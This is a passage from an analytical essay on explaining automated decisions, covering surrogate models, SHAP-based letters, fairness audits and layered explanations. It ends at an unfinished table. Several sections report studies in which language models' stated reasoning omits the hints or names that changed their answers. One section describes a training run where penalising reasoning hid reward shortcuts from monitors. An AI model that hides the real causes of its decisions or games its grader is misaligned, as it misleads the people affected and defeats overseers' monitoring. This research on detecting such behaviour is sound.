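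### Learning from a model that is false

A further argument for approximate explanations comes from science, where false models are often useful. Physics students learn the ideal gas law,

$$PV=nRT$$

which relates a gas's pressure $P$, volume $V$, amount $n$ and temperature $T$ through a constant $R$. The law treats molecules as points that don't attract each other. No such gas exists, but students who learn the law can correctly predict that heating a sealed tank raises the pressure. If a false model can teach people about gases, a false surrogate could teach them about a neural network. The fact that a surrogate works differently from the original is therefore not enough to condemn it.

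The ideal gas law is safe to use because people know where it fails. For one mole of carbon dioxide (44 grams) at 27°C in a 25-litre tank, it agrees to within half a per cent with the van der Waals equation, which allows for the size and attraction of the molecules. In a one-litre tank, the ideal gas law gives 24.6 atmospheres and the van der Waals equation gives about 22.1. An engineer knows what the ideal gas law leaves out and when that matters, and can check the pressure with a gauge.

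A patient who gets a simple account of an AI's diagnosis usually doesn't know what the account omits or whether it is wrong in her case, and she can't run the model again to find out. A refused loan applicant is in the same position. The account may also omit the most important information. The descriptions of a bail model that law students read, for example, left out race.

Páez's *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning* defends simple surrogates, but not as idealizations in the usual senses. Some scientific models are simple because the full calculation is too hard for now, and scientists hope to restore the detail later. Restoring all the detail to a surrogate would only recreate the opaque model. Other scientific models keep only the causes that make a difference, whereas several equally accurate surrogates can rely on different inputs.

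Páez treats a surrogate as a tool that gives people understanding if it helps them use the original model and predict what it will do. The surrogate has to match the model reasonably well, and researchers have to test whether its intended users understand it. Such tests are too rare. In a survey Páez cites, only 36 of 117 papers that evaluated counterfactual explanations included a study with users.

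Researchers tested a surrogate decision tree that imitates an opaque model of diabetes risk. The model, a random forest, classifies patients by their diagnoses, prescriptions and demographic details. People answered more questions about high-risk groups correctly with the tree than with a list of rules. Páez suggests that patients could also learn from the tree that lowering their cholesterol and smoking less would help move them out of the high-risk class.

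But a patient wants to avoid diabetes, and changing the model's output may not achieve that. Suppose the tree put people who take cholesterol pills in the high-risk class because people with high cholesterol get diabetes more often. A patient could use the tree to predict correctly that stopping her pills would improve her classification, but stopping them might damage her health. Páez acknowledges that these surrogates don't supply causal information. A doctor can often add it, so the tree is safer in a consultation than in a letter.

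Buijsman and the 2025 defence by Hatherley and colleagues cite the same experiment, by Wang and Yin, on opposite sides. Buijsman includes it among the studies in which explanations did little to improve people's decisions. Hatherley and colleagues cite it as evidence that explanations helped people predict how a model's output would change. These readings can both be true, because someone can know what a model will do without knowing when it is wrong.

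### Keeping the model out of the final decision

Buijsman proposes using opaque systems for work that doesn't require anyone to explain them. One system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, suggests which tests would most reduce uncertainty about a patient. The doctor then bases the diagnosis on the test results and can explain it fully without mentioning the AI. In a Swedish study of breast screening, an AI system and a radiologist read each scan independently, and a woman had further tests if either detected a possible cancer. A health insurer lets its AI approve claims, but employees examine the rest without its help, so a person can explain every refusal.

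These arrangements avoid much of the dilemma, and they are most convincing where the AI can only add something, such as another test or a quick approval. They protect people less well when the AI determines which cases a person reviews. In the care-management programme, doctors considered patients whom the algorithm had placed in the top 45 per cent. A doctor could have judged each of these patients carefully and given honest medical reasons for each decision, while sicker black patients with lower scores never appeared on her list. To find those patients, someone had to check the health of people below the cut-off.

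## Language models that explain their own decisions

A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write its own explanation of a decision, whereas a hospital needs a separate method to explain the results of a neural network that reads scans. An employer can paste in a job application and ask whether to interview the candidate and why, and the model will produce a decision and a paragraph of reasons.

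When a language model explains its decision about a job candidate in a paragraph, it simplifies a great deal. The model reaches the decision through billions of calculations, and the paragraph may mention three facts about the candidate. The paragraph is more fluent than a list of SHAP values, and the employer can ask for a gentle version for the candidate and a blunt one for the manager. Because the explanation comes from the system that made the decision, readers may also take it for a first-hand account. But a model writes reasons the same way it writes any other text, by producing words that fit what came before. This tends to make the reasons plausible, but it doesn't guarantee that they match how the model made the decision.

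Sometimes a different model makes the decision, and the language model only turns that model's SHAP values into a readable letter. Anyone who has the SHAP values can compare them with the letter, which makes mistakes easier to catch. When a language model justifies its own decision, there are no comparable values to check the explanation against, so researchers have to find other ways to learn what influenced the decision.

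### Planting a cause and looking for it in the reasons

One way to test a model's explanation is to add something to a question that changes the model's answer, then check whether the explanation mentions it. Turpin and colleagues did this in 2023 with models that wrote out their reasoning before answering. They also used questions designed to reveal social stereotypes. Veldanda notes in *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) that the models' reasoning often justified a stereotyped answer without mentioning the stereotypical feature that had influenced it.

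Those models are long out of date, and developers now train reasoning models to work through a problem at length before answering. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic planted six kinds of hint in multiple-choice questions. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that when a hint changed the answer, the reasoning of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it only 25 per cent of the time, and that of DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. Reasoning that left out the hint also tended to be longer, so a longer explanation is not necessarily more faithful.

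Young ran a similar test on 12 reasoning models, most of which anyone can download. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and again with each of six hints, which all pointed to the same wrong answer. In 10,276 cases the model switched to the hinted answer, and Young calculated

$$\text{acknowledgement rate}=\frac{\text{switches where the reasoning acknowledged the hint}}{\text{all switches to the hinted answer}}$$

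The overall rate was 69.7 per cent. It ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's size made little difference. The kind of hint mattered more:

| Hint | Acknowledgement rate |
|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question contain an answer key | 69.9% |
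| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Somebody got this answer by breaking into the answer key | 79.4% |

The reasoning mentioned a stolen answer key much more often than ordinary social pressure. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes that reasoning will reveal discrimination, because a candidate's name is part of the file and therefore subtler than any of these hints.

The rates also depend on how researchers count. For the main figures, Young had another language model judge whether the reasoning relied on the hint. Counting any matching keyword instead gave 82.6 per cent overall and 97.3 per cent for hints giving the professor's opinion. The reasoning nearly always mentioned the professor, but in almost half of the cases it did not present the answer as depending on the professor's opinion. Young's main figure for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8 per cent, nearly twice Anthropic's.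 Young attributes the difference to clearer hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement.

By a rough keyword count, the models mentioned the hint in their reasoning in about 87.5 per cent of cases, but in their final answers in only 28.6 per cent. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. Young describes this as systematic suppression, but it may simply be that answers to multiple-choice questions are short and leave out most of the reasoning. Either way, a rejected candidate who sees only the answer learns less than an employer who can read the reasoning.

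### Neutral reasons for biased hiring decisions

Hiring experiments vary the candidate's name instead of planting a hint. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave language models 111 real information technology résumés, changing the names to suggest a black or white candidate, or a man or a woman. Every prompt told the model not to discriminate. When the prompt contained little else, the models treated the groups almost alike. When it also described a real company and its culture, or asked for only the best candidates, interview rates differed between groups by up to 12 percentage points.

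The gaps consistently favoured black candidates over white ones and women over men. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the phrases about diversity in Meta's description of its culture were causing the gaps, but the gaps were about as large without those phrases.

They then searched the reasons GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave in settings where their decisions were biased. Neither keyword searches nor a review by GPT-4o found any mention of race or gender. They also examined the longer reasoning of Claude 4 Sonnet in a setting where it picked black and female candidates 10 to 11 points more often. Changing the name changed the decision for 63 résumés, and the reasoning never mentioned this.

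A few of those 63 decisions may have changed by chance, since small changes to a prompt can affect a language model's answer unpredictably. But chance would favour each group about equally often, so it is unlikely to explain a gap of 10 points.

The reasons may have been true. The model's explanation may include a lack of management experience, and the candidate may really lack it. But if the same résumé got an interview under another name, the missing experience doesn't explain the different outcomes. The rejected candidate would see a sensible reason and have no cause to suspect unfair treatment, like the loan applicants born abroad whose letters cited their short credit histories.

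Asking a model for reasons can also change its decisions. With Meta's description in the prompt, the commercial models showed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no, and no measurable gap when they reasoned first. The gap returned when the prompt told them to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026), a study of hiring with anonymised résumés, therefore compares prompts that require a short explanation with prompts that don't. An employer who audits a hiring model should use the exact prompt it uses for real candidates.

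### The same decision with different justifications

Two people can also get the same decision but unequal explanations. Veldanda tested this with 80 invented scenarios in hiring, medical triage, credit and law. Each scenario had two versions that differed only in a detail, such as a name, that suggested the person's sex, race, age or religion. Five language models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, explained the decision. The explanations for the two versions differed in length by 30 words on average.

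Veldanda reports significant differences on all eight measures, which include length, tone and the number of distinct reasons. This is weak evidence of discrimination, because the test used the size of each difference and ignored its direction. If a man gets a 100-word explanation and a woman gets 110 words, and in the next scenario the lengths are reversed, the average difference is 10 words, although neither sex gets longer explanations overall. Almost any variation in wording would produce a significant result on such a test. Comparing pairs of names from the same group would have shown how much the explanations vary even when the group stays the same.

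A second analysis took direction into account and found 4 significant differences in 25 comparisons, compared with about one expected by chance. Women got 17 more words than men and slightly more distinct reasons. Muslims got about 1.5 fewer distinct reasons than Christians, in slightly more difficult language, but this comparison used only eight scenarios. There may be real differences between groups, but the evidence is weak.

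The differences between models were much clearer. The two explanations differed by 74 words on average with Qwen3 32B and by 12.6 with Llama 3.3 70B. Qwen3 sometimes wrote several paragraphs for one person and fewer than ten words for the other, which is unequal treatment even if chance determines who gets the shorter one. Veldanda told Qwen3 and GPT-OSS-120B to ignore personal characteristics, or to explain every decision equally thoroughly. Neither instruction significantly reduced the differences in length.

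The prompts in this study stated an outcome and asked the model to justify it, so the models were explaining decisions they had not made. Veldanda also asked each model to justify the opposite outcome in the same scenario. A bank could do this with a decision from any source and give the applicant a fluent pseudo-explanation. Zhou and Joachims had to search court records for facts that could defend either decision about a defendant, but a language model can write both justifications on request.

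### Turning SHAP values into letters

When a language model writes letters from SHAP values, its task is closer to translation, but Van den Bulck and colleagues found that it can be less faithful for some groups than for others. They trained random forests to predict bad credit risks, staff departures, school failures and bar exam failures. They attached an unfavourable decision to each prediction, such as a refused loan, and chose 100 people from each dataset who would receive one. They gave each language model the person's file and the three inputs with the largest SHAP values, and had it explain the decision in a letter. They then checked whether the letters correctly described the facts about the person, whether each input helped or hurt, and the inputs' order of importance.

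| Model | Facts correct | Directions correct | Order correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | 98.6% | 92.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 94.4% | 90.6% |
| Mistral Large | 95.0% | 89.7% | 80.5% |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9% | 76.2% | 72.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.5% | 71.2% | 72.5% |

The directions matter most to someone who wants to do better next time. If mistakes about the three inputs were independent, about 36 per cent of GPT-4o mini's letters would get all three directions right, compared with 96 per cent of Claude's. But mistakes probably cluster in certain letters, so the true share for GPT-4o mini may be higher.

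In 86 per cent of the mistakes about direction, the letter gave something that had helped the person as a reason for the unfavourable decision. For example, the credit model counted a "critical" credit history in applicants' favour. GPT-4o mini never described this correctly, whereas Claude and GPT-4.1 usually did. A regulator would want to know why a critical credit history helps, since the reason might be a fault in the data or the model. A letter saying that the history hurt the applicant sounds sensible, but it hides this possible fault.

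In data on Saudi employees, having one to five years of work experience counted in a person's favour, but GPT-4o mini described it as a drawback in 37 of 39 letters. Women were twice as likely as men to have this much experience (53 against 26 per cent). As a result, GPT-4o mini correctly stated whether the most important input helped or hurt for 37 per cent of women and 70 per cent of men. A woman who believed her letter might spend years gaining experience, even though the model had counted her short work history in her favour.

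Younger employees had the same problem. When the researchers changed only the age in these employees' files, the letters stayed about as inaccurate as before, which suggests that the language model was not reacting to age itself. Hiding people's age and sex from it would therefore not have solved the problem.

The models invented reasons in some letters because they had no good ones to give. In a third of the school cases, all three inputs had lowered the student's estimated risk of failing. The researchers assigned remedial classes to anyone whose risk was above 10 per cent, so even a student with a good record could be assigned to them. An honest letter would have mentioned this low threshold. Mistral Large and Ministral presented strengths as weaknesses, and wrote about past challenges to students who had never failed a class.

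Giving the language model a protected trait caused different mistakes. GPT-4o mini wrote letters telling some students in poor health that their health could harm their results, although the prompt stated that the school's model had not used health. Such letters make the school's model look less fair than it is.

In 38 per cent of its letters to non-white law school applicants, Claude assured them that race and gender had played no part in the decision. It did so in only 12 per cent of letters to white applicants. When the researchers relabelled the non-white applicants as white, the figure for them fell to 10 per cent. The letters were limited to 250 words, so the assurance left less room for other facts. Letters to non-white applicants covered 14.7 per cent of the other facts in their files when Claude knew their race, and 28 per cent when it did not.

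The most faithful models, Claude and GPT-4.1, were also the most expensive. Such models tend to get cheaper, but for now a bank that runs a small model on its own computers to protect customers' data may send less accurate letters. The study used a single prompt and one letter per person in each condition, and another language model checked the letters. That model made no mistakes on 94 of the 100 letters that the researchers reviewed by hand. The researchers did not test whether readers noticed errors in the letters.

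If SHAP credits the wrong inputs, even a perfectly accurate letter will repeat the mistake in clear prose.

### Cleaner reasoning with more silent shortcuts

An employer that finds an embarrassing reason in a model's reasoning may want to train the model not to write it. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) shows how this can go wrong. Google published it in October 2026 with a shorter overview of its latest safety work, Dragan and Popa's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026). Cheng (2026) quotes the relevant passage of the report in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

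It describes a small training run, not part of any released model, that put pressure on the written reasoning as well as the results. Models in training sometimes find shortcuts that earn a good grade without doing the task properly, and they often mention this in their reasoning. During the run, words linked to these shortcuts became 61 per cent less common in the reasoning. But signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26 per cent more common, and the share of shortcuts that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

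If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26 per cent, from 100 to 126, the number left unmentioned would have risen from about 11 to 46. Anyone who monitored the model by searching its reasoning for suspicious words would have concluded that the problem was shrinking. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in a comparable run without pressure on the reasoning, so that pressure is the likely cause.

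Google's run did not involve race or sex, but an employer could make the same mistake by penalising a hiring model whenever its reasons mention a candidate's sex. The model might learn to leave sex out of its reasons but still favour one group.

### What auditors can learn from the reasons

Stated reasoning is still useful evidence, though it misses a lot. Rajwal, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?*, measured 11 kinds of bias in five language models and found that bias in the reasoning was correlated with bias in the answers, though usually below 0.6. At a correlation of 0.6, bias in the reasoning would account for 36 per cent of the variation in the answers' bias. Young also cites a study in which reasoning models were substantially more faithful than other language models.

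An auditor can learn more from the reasons than an applicant can, because she can read many of them. Suppose race tipped the balance in one refusal in ten, and the letters mentioned it in 28.6 per cent of those cases, the rate at which final answers mentioned the hint in Young's test. An applicant who was affected would probably read nothing about race. An auditor who read 100 refusals would have a good chance of finding at least one mention:

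$$1-(1-0.1\times 0.286)^{100}\approx 0.95$$

This assumes that each letter is independent of the others. If a model never mentions race, as in Karvonen and Marks's experiment, an auditor could read 10,000 letters and find nothing. So although a letter that gives race as a reason is good evidence of a problem, finding no such letters does little to show that the decisions are fair. A keyword search would also flag Claude's assurances that race played no part, so somebody has to read the results.

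Researchers can also bypass the text and examine the model's internal activity, the numbers it computes while processing a résumé. Karvonen and Marks recorded this activity for texts about black and white people, and for texts about men and women. The difference between the two averages gives a direction $u$ that tracks race or sex. They then adjusted the activity $v$ for every résumé:

$$v'=v-\bigl(\langle v,u\rangle-b\bigr)\,u$$

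Here $\langle v,u\rangle$ is the résumé's position along that direction, and $b$ is the midpoint between the two groups. If texts about one group average 8 and texts about the other average 2, the adjustment sets every résumé's position to 5. The model then has much less information about the candidate's race or sex to act on.

The adjustment cut the gaps in interview rates to below 2.5 points in every test, and usually below 1. It also worked when the résumé gave no name but mentioned a historically black college. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by between 0.1 and 3.7 points, depending on the model. The method requires access to the model's internal activity, so Karvonen and Marks could apply it only to models they could run themselves. They tested it only on gaps between black and white candidates and between men and women.

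An auditor of a hiring model can combine several checks, which answer different questions about fairness:

| Check | What it can establish | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the reasons | The model gave an improper reason | Influences that the reasons omit |
| Comparing letters with SHAP values | One group gets more wrong reasons | Errors in SHAP and unfair decisions |
| Changing the name and running the model again | The name affects the decision | Proxies elsewhere in the file, such as a college |
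| Counting decisions by group | The groups' interview rates differ | The cause of the difference |
| Adjusting internal activity | The gap depends on what the model encodes about race or sex | Traits that nobody tested |

Auditors also need to measure the decisions themselves, even when they have better explanations. *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag, 2026) describes an attempt to make a small language model fairer by reducing its use of stereotypes. The model reads cases from the European Court of Human Rights and predicts which rights the applicants claimed a state had violated. The change did not reduce the differences between groups or affect accuracy, but it made the SHAP explanations less faithful on one of two measures in all five repetitions. An auditor who judged fairness by the quality of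 the explanations would therefore have wrongly concluded that fairness had changed.

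## Explaining a decision in layers

Someone auditing a hiring model needs to see thousands of decisions and perhaps the model itself, while a rejected candidate mainly wants to know about one. A layered explanation is meant to serve both. Everyone affected gets a short account, anyone can ask for more detail, and auditors get full technical access. Each layer should also let readers check the shorter one before it for false statements.

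Explaining a decision in layers could avoid the choice between a summary that may be wrong and a model that nobody can follow. An applicant would not have to follow the model if other people had checked the summary for her. An auditor can run the model's five hundred decision trees on any file and compare the result with what the lender told the applicant, even though he can't trace a decision through them.

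### British guidance and European impact assessments

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, and The Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, published guidance called *Explaining decisions made with AI*. In *Task 6*, which covers presenting explanations, the ICO advises organisations to give people the most relevant information first and put the rest behind links or expandable sections, to avoid overloading them. People should also be able to discuss the decision with a competent human being.

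The organisation chooses what to put in the first layer. It can include information about the reasons for the decision, who is responsible, the data, fairness, safety and performance, and the likely impact. Under the ICO's *Task 1*, it may leave out the reasons and the people responsible. A lender could therefore follow the guidance without explaining in its first message why it refused a loan. All the layers are for the person affected, so an auditor would need another way to access the model.

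The guidance is voluntary, and *Part 2* describes it as good practice, not a statutory code. The ICO put it under review after the Data (Use and Access) Act became law in June 2025. The ICO (2026) also consulted on separate draft guidance about automated decisions. That draft warns against "overly-technical or complex explanations", according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance*. Since 12 May 2026, regulations have required the ICO to write a statutory code on AI and automated decisions, as Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026) explains. In November, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed its guidance on these subjects as forthcoming.

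*Algorithmic Impact Assessments Under the GDPR* (Kaminski and Malgieri, 2021) starts from the company's duties instead of the applicant's request. Article 35 of the GDPR requires organisations to assess the risks of some kinds of data processing in advance. Kaminski and Malgieri want companies to use these assessments to produce "multi-layered explanations". *Multi-layered explanations from algorithmic impact assessments in the GDPR* lists three layers: general information about the algorithm, explanations about groups, and a legal justification of each decision.

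The layer about groups is the main advantage over the British version, because a lender would have to consider how its model treats immigrants before refusing any. But the lender writes the assessment itself and may overlook or play down a problem. Kaminski and Malgieri acknowledge shortcomings in impact assessments and call for a standard model.

### One refused loan

Suppose a British lender uses the same model as the American lender whose applicants needed both a higher income and a longer credit history. The pass mark is 70. A woman who moved to Britain two years ago earns £21,000, and the lender refuses her. Her letter reads:

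> We refused your application because your income (£21,000) and your credit history (two years) are both below the level we need. Raising only one of them would not have changed the result. An automated system made this decision. You can ask for the details and share them with an adviser, or call us to speak to someone who can review the decision.

She goes to an adviser at a debt charity, who asks for the details. The lender sends every item in her file with its source, and the scores that the model gives when only the two facts in the letter change:

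| Income | Credit history | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| £21,000 | 2 years | 40 | Refused |
| £25,000 | 2 years | 50 | Refused |
| £21,000 | 5 years | 60 | Refused |
| £25,000 | 5 years | 100 | Approved |

The lender adds that these scores come from the version of the model it used when it refused her, and that it may use a different version next year.

An auditor gets the model, the files and decisions for all 1,000 people who applied that year, every letter, and the repayment records. He also gets the applicants' countries of birth from a survey. He finds that the lender approved 320 of the 800 applicants born in Britain (40%) but only 40 of the 200 born abroad (20%), a gap of 20 percentage points.

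The three readers can find different faults:

| Reader | Can find | Would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant | A wrong fact in the letter, or an openly improper reason | Errors elsewhere in her file, and false reasons that sound sensible |
| Adviser | Other errors in the file, and advice that the scores contradict | Invented scores, and differences between groups |
| Auditor | Approval gaps, proxies, and letters or scores that don't match the model | Facts that nobody recorded |

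The lender could tell the applicant about the approval gap, but she could not check the figure. She may have repaid loans abroad for twenty years, which neither the adviser nor the auditor can see in her British file. The lender and the applicant therefore need to inform each other, which is a good argument for the ICO's advice to treat an explanation as a conversation.

The auditor can't yet tell whether the gap is justified. The lender has repayment records only for people it approved, and all of them had long credit histories. To find out whether people with short histories repay, the auditor would need records from another lender.

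The auditor can check the letters by rerunning a sample of the files. Suppose 8 letters are false, all of them among the 160 sent to refused applicants born abroad. A random sample of 100 from all 640 refusals would have about a 75 per cent chance of including at least one false letter. If the auditor drew all 100 from the refused applicants born abroad, the chance would be above 99.9 per cent.

Regulators may not get this much access. *Unpacking the Black Box* (2021) considers regulators who can see only part of a lender's model, and finds that they do better with explanations aimed at the inputs most closely related to differences between groups, which a general summary can miss. These explanations helped especially with differences in approval rates, and the credit scores still predicted risk well. At the British lender, such an explanation would focus on credit history rather than income,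 because applicants born in Britain and those born abroad have similar incomes.

### What readers add to a correct explanation

Layers can be accurate and still mislead. Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* with 200 people in the UK, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning. The participants saw explanations of models that classify people as at high or low risk of a disease. The models were simple enough for the researchers to make sure every explanation was faithful, so any misunderstanding came from the reader.

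Each participant saw four kinds of explanation and judged two statements about each one as true, false or impossible to infer. The explanation gave enough information to judge one statement but not the other. For example, a chart showed how much each input mattered overall, and one statement was that a higher body mass index and more insulin would raise the predicted risk. The right answer was "cannot infer", because the chart did not show whether each input raised or lowered the risk.

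| Explanation | Right about what it contained | Noticed what it left out |
|---|---|---|
| Chart of each input's overall importance | 68% | about 20% |
| Plot of how two inputs affect one person's result | 85% | about 24% |
| Counterfactual | 53% | 39% |
| The model itself | 50% | about 27% |

The three approximate figures follow from the weights in the study's regression. Guessing among the three answers would have been right 33 per cent of the time, so for three of the four explanations people did worse than chance at noticing what was missing. People who misread the importance chart were more confident than those who saw its limits.

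Xuan and colleagues conclude that explanations people find easy to understand are more likely to mislead them. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. "Cannot infer" was never the right answer for statements that tested understanding and always the right answer for statements that tested whether people noticed gaps, so people who disliked that answer would do well on understanding and badly on noticing gaps. People confused by the counterfactual may also have chosen "cannot infer" and got credit for noticing a gap. Still, most participants drew conclusions that the explanations didn't support.

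Half of the participants who saw the model itself, as either a small decision tree or an equation with a table of weights, misjudged what it showed. This is a reason for caution about replacing explanations with interpretable models. A points table like SCHUFA's may be easier to understand, but a lender that publishes its model should still expect many customers to need an adviser.

### Pairing explanations

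A lender could add a warning about what its explanation leaves out. But Xuan, Sokol and colleagues (2025) point out in *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* that every explanation leaves out too much to list, and that a warning helps only readers who understand it. They propose adding a second, complementary explanation that covers what people are likely to misunderstand about the first.

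In their example, a feature attribution shows that cholesterol contributed most to a patient's predicted risk of a heart attack. The patient may conclude that lowering her cholesterol is enough. A counterfactual corrects this by showing that slightly lower blood pressure and more exercise together would change the prediction. If she saw only the counterfactual, she could think that cholesterol matters less than blood pressure, a mistake the attribution corrects.

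The two explanations should overlap enough for people to connect them but not so much that the second is a repeat. The proposal expresses the gain from adding explanation $Y$ to explanation $X$ as

$$IG(Y,X)=H(Y)-I(X;Y)$$

where $H(Y)$ is the amount of intelligible information in $Y$ and $I(X;Y)$ is the amount that the two share. If a counterfactual contains six useful facts and the applicant already has two of them from the attribution, the gain is four. This is more a way of thinking than a measurement, because the suggested stand-ins for $H$, such as length or the number of inputs, don't show how much a reader has understood. The proposal also left it to later user studies to find out whether pairs prevent more mistakes than warnings do.

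The refused applicant's letter already pairs a simple explanation with a correction of the misunderstanding it is likely to cause. It names income and credit history, then says that fixing only one would not be enough. The correction takes one extra sentence, and she gets it even if she never asks for the second layer.

### Who asks for more

*Progressive Disclosure* (2018) recommends showing a risk score with a short explanation in ordinary language and giving more detail only when someone asks. The idea came partly from a participant in a user study who asked, "Can I click this?" Research on conversation gives it some support, since people usually explain things to each other when the situation calls for it. But the recommendation came from user studies, not from an experiment on layering. *Designing Explainable AI for Healthcare Reviews* (2026) describes a similar design that gives a plain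 summary, then the passages that influenced the result, then a ranking of inputs. Its developers still had to build and test it.

If most people stop at the short account, the other layers help them only indirectly. Suppose 50 of 1,000 refused applicants have a mistake in their files that the letter doesn't mention, and one in twenty asks for the details. Two or three of the 50 would see the mistake. The real number could be even lower, because people have to sense that something is missing before they ask, and the illusion of explanatory depth makes them think they already understand. In the experiment by Xuan and colleagues, people who drew a false conclusion from the importance chart were especially confident, so they would have had little reason to click for more details.

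Conversation may help, because an adviser can hear a misunderstanding and correct it even if the applicant doesn't know what to ask. *On the Impact of Explanations on Understanding of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Schmude, Koesten and colleagues, 2023) describes a study in which 30 people had an Austrian system for predicting job-seekers' chances of employment explained to them through text, conversation or an interactive display. Conversation made participants more engaged and gave the researchers more insight into what participants had understood. The study was small and based on interviews. Talking to every refused applicant would also be expensive.

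The Austrian system, which never went into regular use, also shows that a general description can sometimes expose unfairness without an audit. It counted caring responsibilities only for women, and anyone who read the list of inputs could object to that.

### When more detail earns trust it doesn't deserve

People who do ask for more detail may end up trusting the system too much. In the bar-exam experiment, extra charts increased trust in a model that failed every black man. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) found that adding text written by a language model to explanation charts raised people's ratings of their own understanding by about a third of a point and their trust by about a quarter of a point. But these ratings don't measure whether people understood the system or whether it deserved their trust.

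*Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025) found that the form and interactivity of explanations also affected how much people said they trusted a system. It recommends interactive counterfactuals as a way to build trust, but a lender could also use them to build trust in a bad model.

The danger depends on what the extra layer contains. A table of scores can prove a letter wrong, but a chart comparing the applicant's income with other people's mostly makes the decision look thorough. The bail study came closest to testing whether people trust an unfair model when they can ask for more detail. Only one of the six law students who could ask further questions trusted the model.

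### Layers that describe different things

A lender might write the letter from a list of standard reasons, produce the adviser's details with SHAP, and show the auditor a newer version of the model. Each layer could look reasonable even if no two described the same decision. Keeping the version of the model that made each decision would prevent some of this, because the auditor could rerun it.

Some layers can also explain a decision while others justify it. *Explanation < Justification* (Gillis and Simons, 2019) distinguishes explaining what an institution's rules are from justifying why it has them. "People with short credit histories miss more payments" might justify the lender's rule without showing that the rule decided this case. The table of scores shows how the model reached the decision but doesn't justify it. Kaminski and Malgieri's layers include both explanations and justifications,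 so a company using them would have to say which was which.

Gillis and Simons think institutions should justify their systems to regulators who have enough information, resources and powers, not just to isolated individuals. This fits the example, where the applicant and her adviser could check everything they received and still not discover the approval gap.

### What layering would need to work

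The short account must be safe for people who read nothing else. Xuan and colleagues' experiment suggests that single explanations often aren't, and it is not yet known whether pairs are safer. People with a mistake in their files must also reach the layer that would reveal it. None of the studies of layered designs measured whether they do. A lender could measure this by comparing how often people ask for details when their files contain an error and when they don't.

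Checking that the layers match is easier, at least in research. Comparing letters with SHAP values exposed the language models that described strengths as weaknesses, and anyone with the original model can test a counterfactual by running the model on it. There is no comparable evidence that the extra detail makes people more suspicious of bad models without also making them distrust good ones. An experiment to test this would have to show people good and bad models, with and without the second layer.

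The evidence is strongest for the auditor's layer. Researchers found the racial bias in the American care-management algorithm because they had both its scores and the patients' health records. But an audit may come months after a loan is refused, and the applicant still won't have the loan unless someone can overturn the decision.

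## Explanations that let people contest a decision

An applicant usually has to show that a refusal was wrong to get it overturned, and even a clear and faithful explanation may not help her do that. The EU's Court of Justice expects explanations of automated decisions to help people challenge those decisions, and it has suggested using counterfactuals. Two papers from 2026 argue that counterfactuals are poorly suited to this purpose.

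### Advice and grounds for complaint

*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) distinguishes three purposes an explanation can serve. Justification shows that an institution is entitled to use a model at all, for instance because the model is reliable and treats groups fairly. Recourse is advice on what a person can change to get a better decision next time. The paper defines contestability as giving a person information she can use to demand that the institution revoke a decision it has already made.

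The British lender has recorded that its applicant earns £21,000 and has a two-year credit history. The model would approve her with an income of £25,000 and a five-year history, so recourse would mean finding better-paid work and waiting three years. That is sensible advice if she would struggle to repay the loan now. But if she repaid loans abroad for twenty years and could easily repay this one, the lender has misjudged her, and she would spend three years making up for its mistake. And if the lender recorded her income wrongly and she already earns £25,000, telling her to find better-paid work is useless.

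Recourse assumes that the refusal was right and that the two sides are cooperating. In a dispute, their interests conflict, and the institution may prefer that the person it refused never finds a mistake.

People need different facts to contest a decision than to get a better result next time. If a job applicant would have got an interview had he been three years younger, that fact is useless as advice, but it could be his best argument in a complaint. An institution that looks only for changes people can make will never find this fact.

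A person needs stronger evidence to overturn a decision than to have it reviewed. Huang and Grote ask only whether an explanation is enough to start a review.

### When a refusal is wrong

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, ask what evidence should persuade a decision-maker to reverse a decision. They start by separating the decision that a bank actually makes from two kinds of correct decision:

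- The normatively correct decision matches the fact that the bank cares about but can't observe, which is whether the applicant would repay. If $y$ is 1 for someone who would repay and 0 for someone who would not, this decision is $d^*=y$.
- The epistemically correct decision is the one that her true data $x$ support. If $p(x)$ is the share of people with those data who repay, the bank should lend when $p(x)>\tau$, where the threshold $\tau$ reflects how much risk it accepts.
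- The actual decision depends on the model's estimate $\hat p$ and on the data in the bank's file, $\tilde x$, either of which may be wrong. The bank lends when $\hat p(\tilde x)>\tau$.

Suppose a bank lends when the chance of repayment is above 80 per cent, and refuses three women:

| | People with her data who repay | Model's estimate | Would she repay? | The refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
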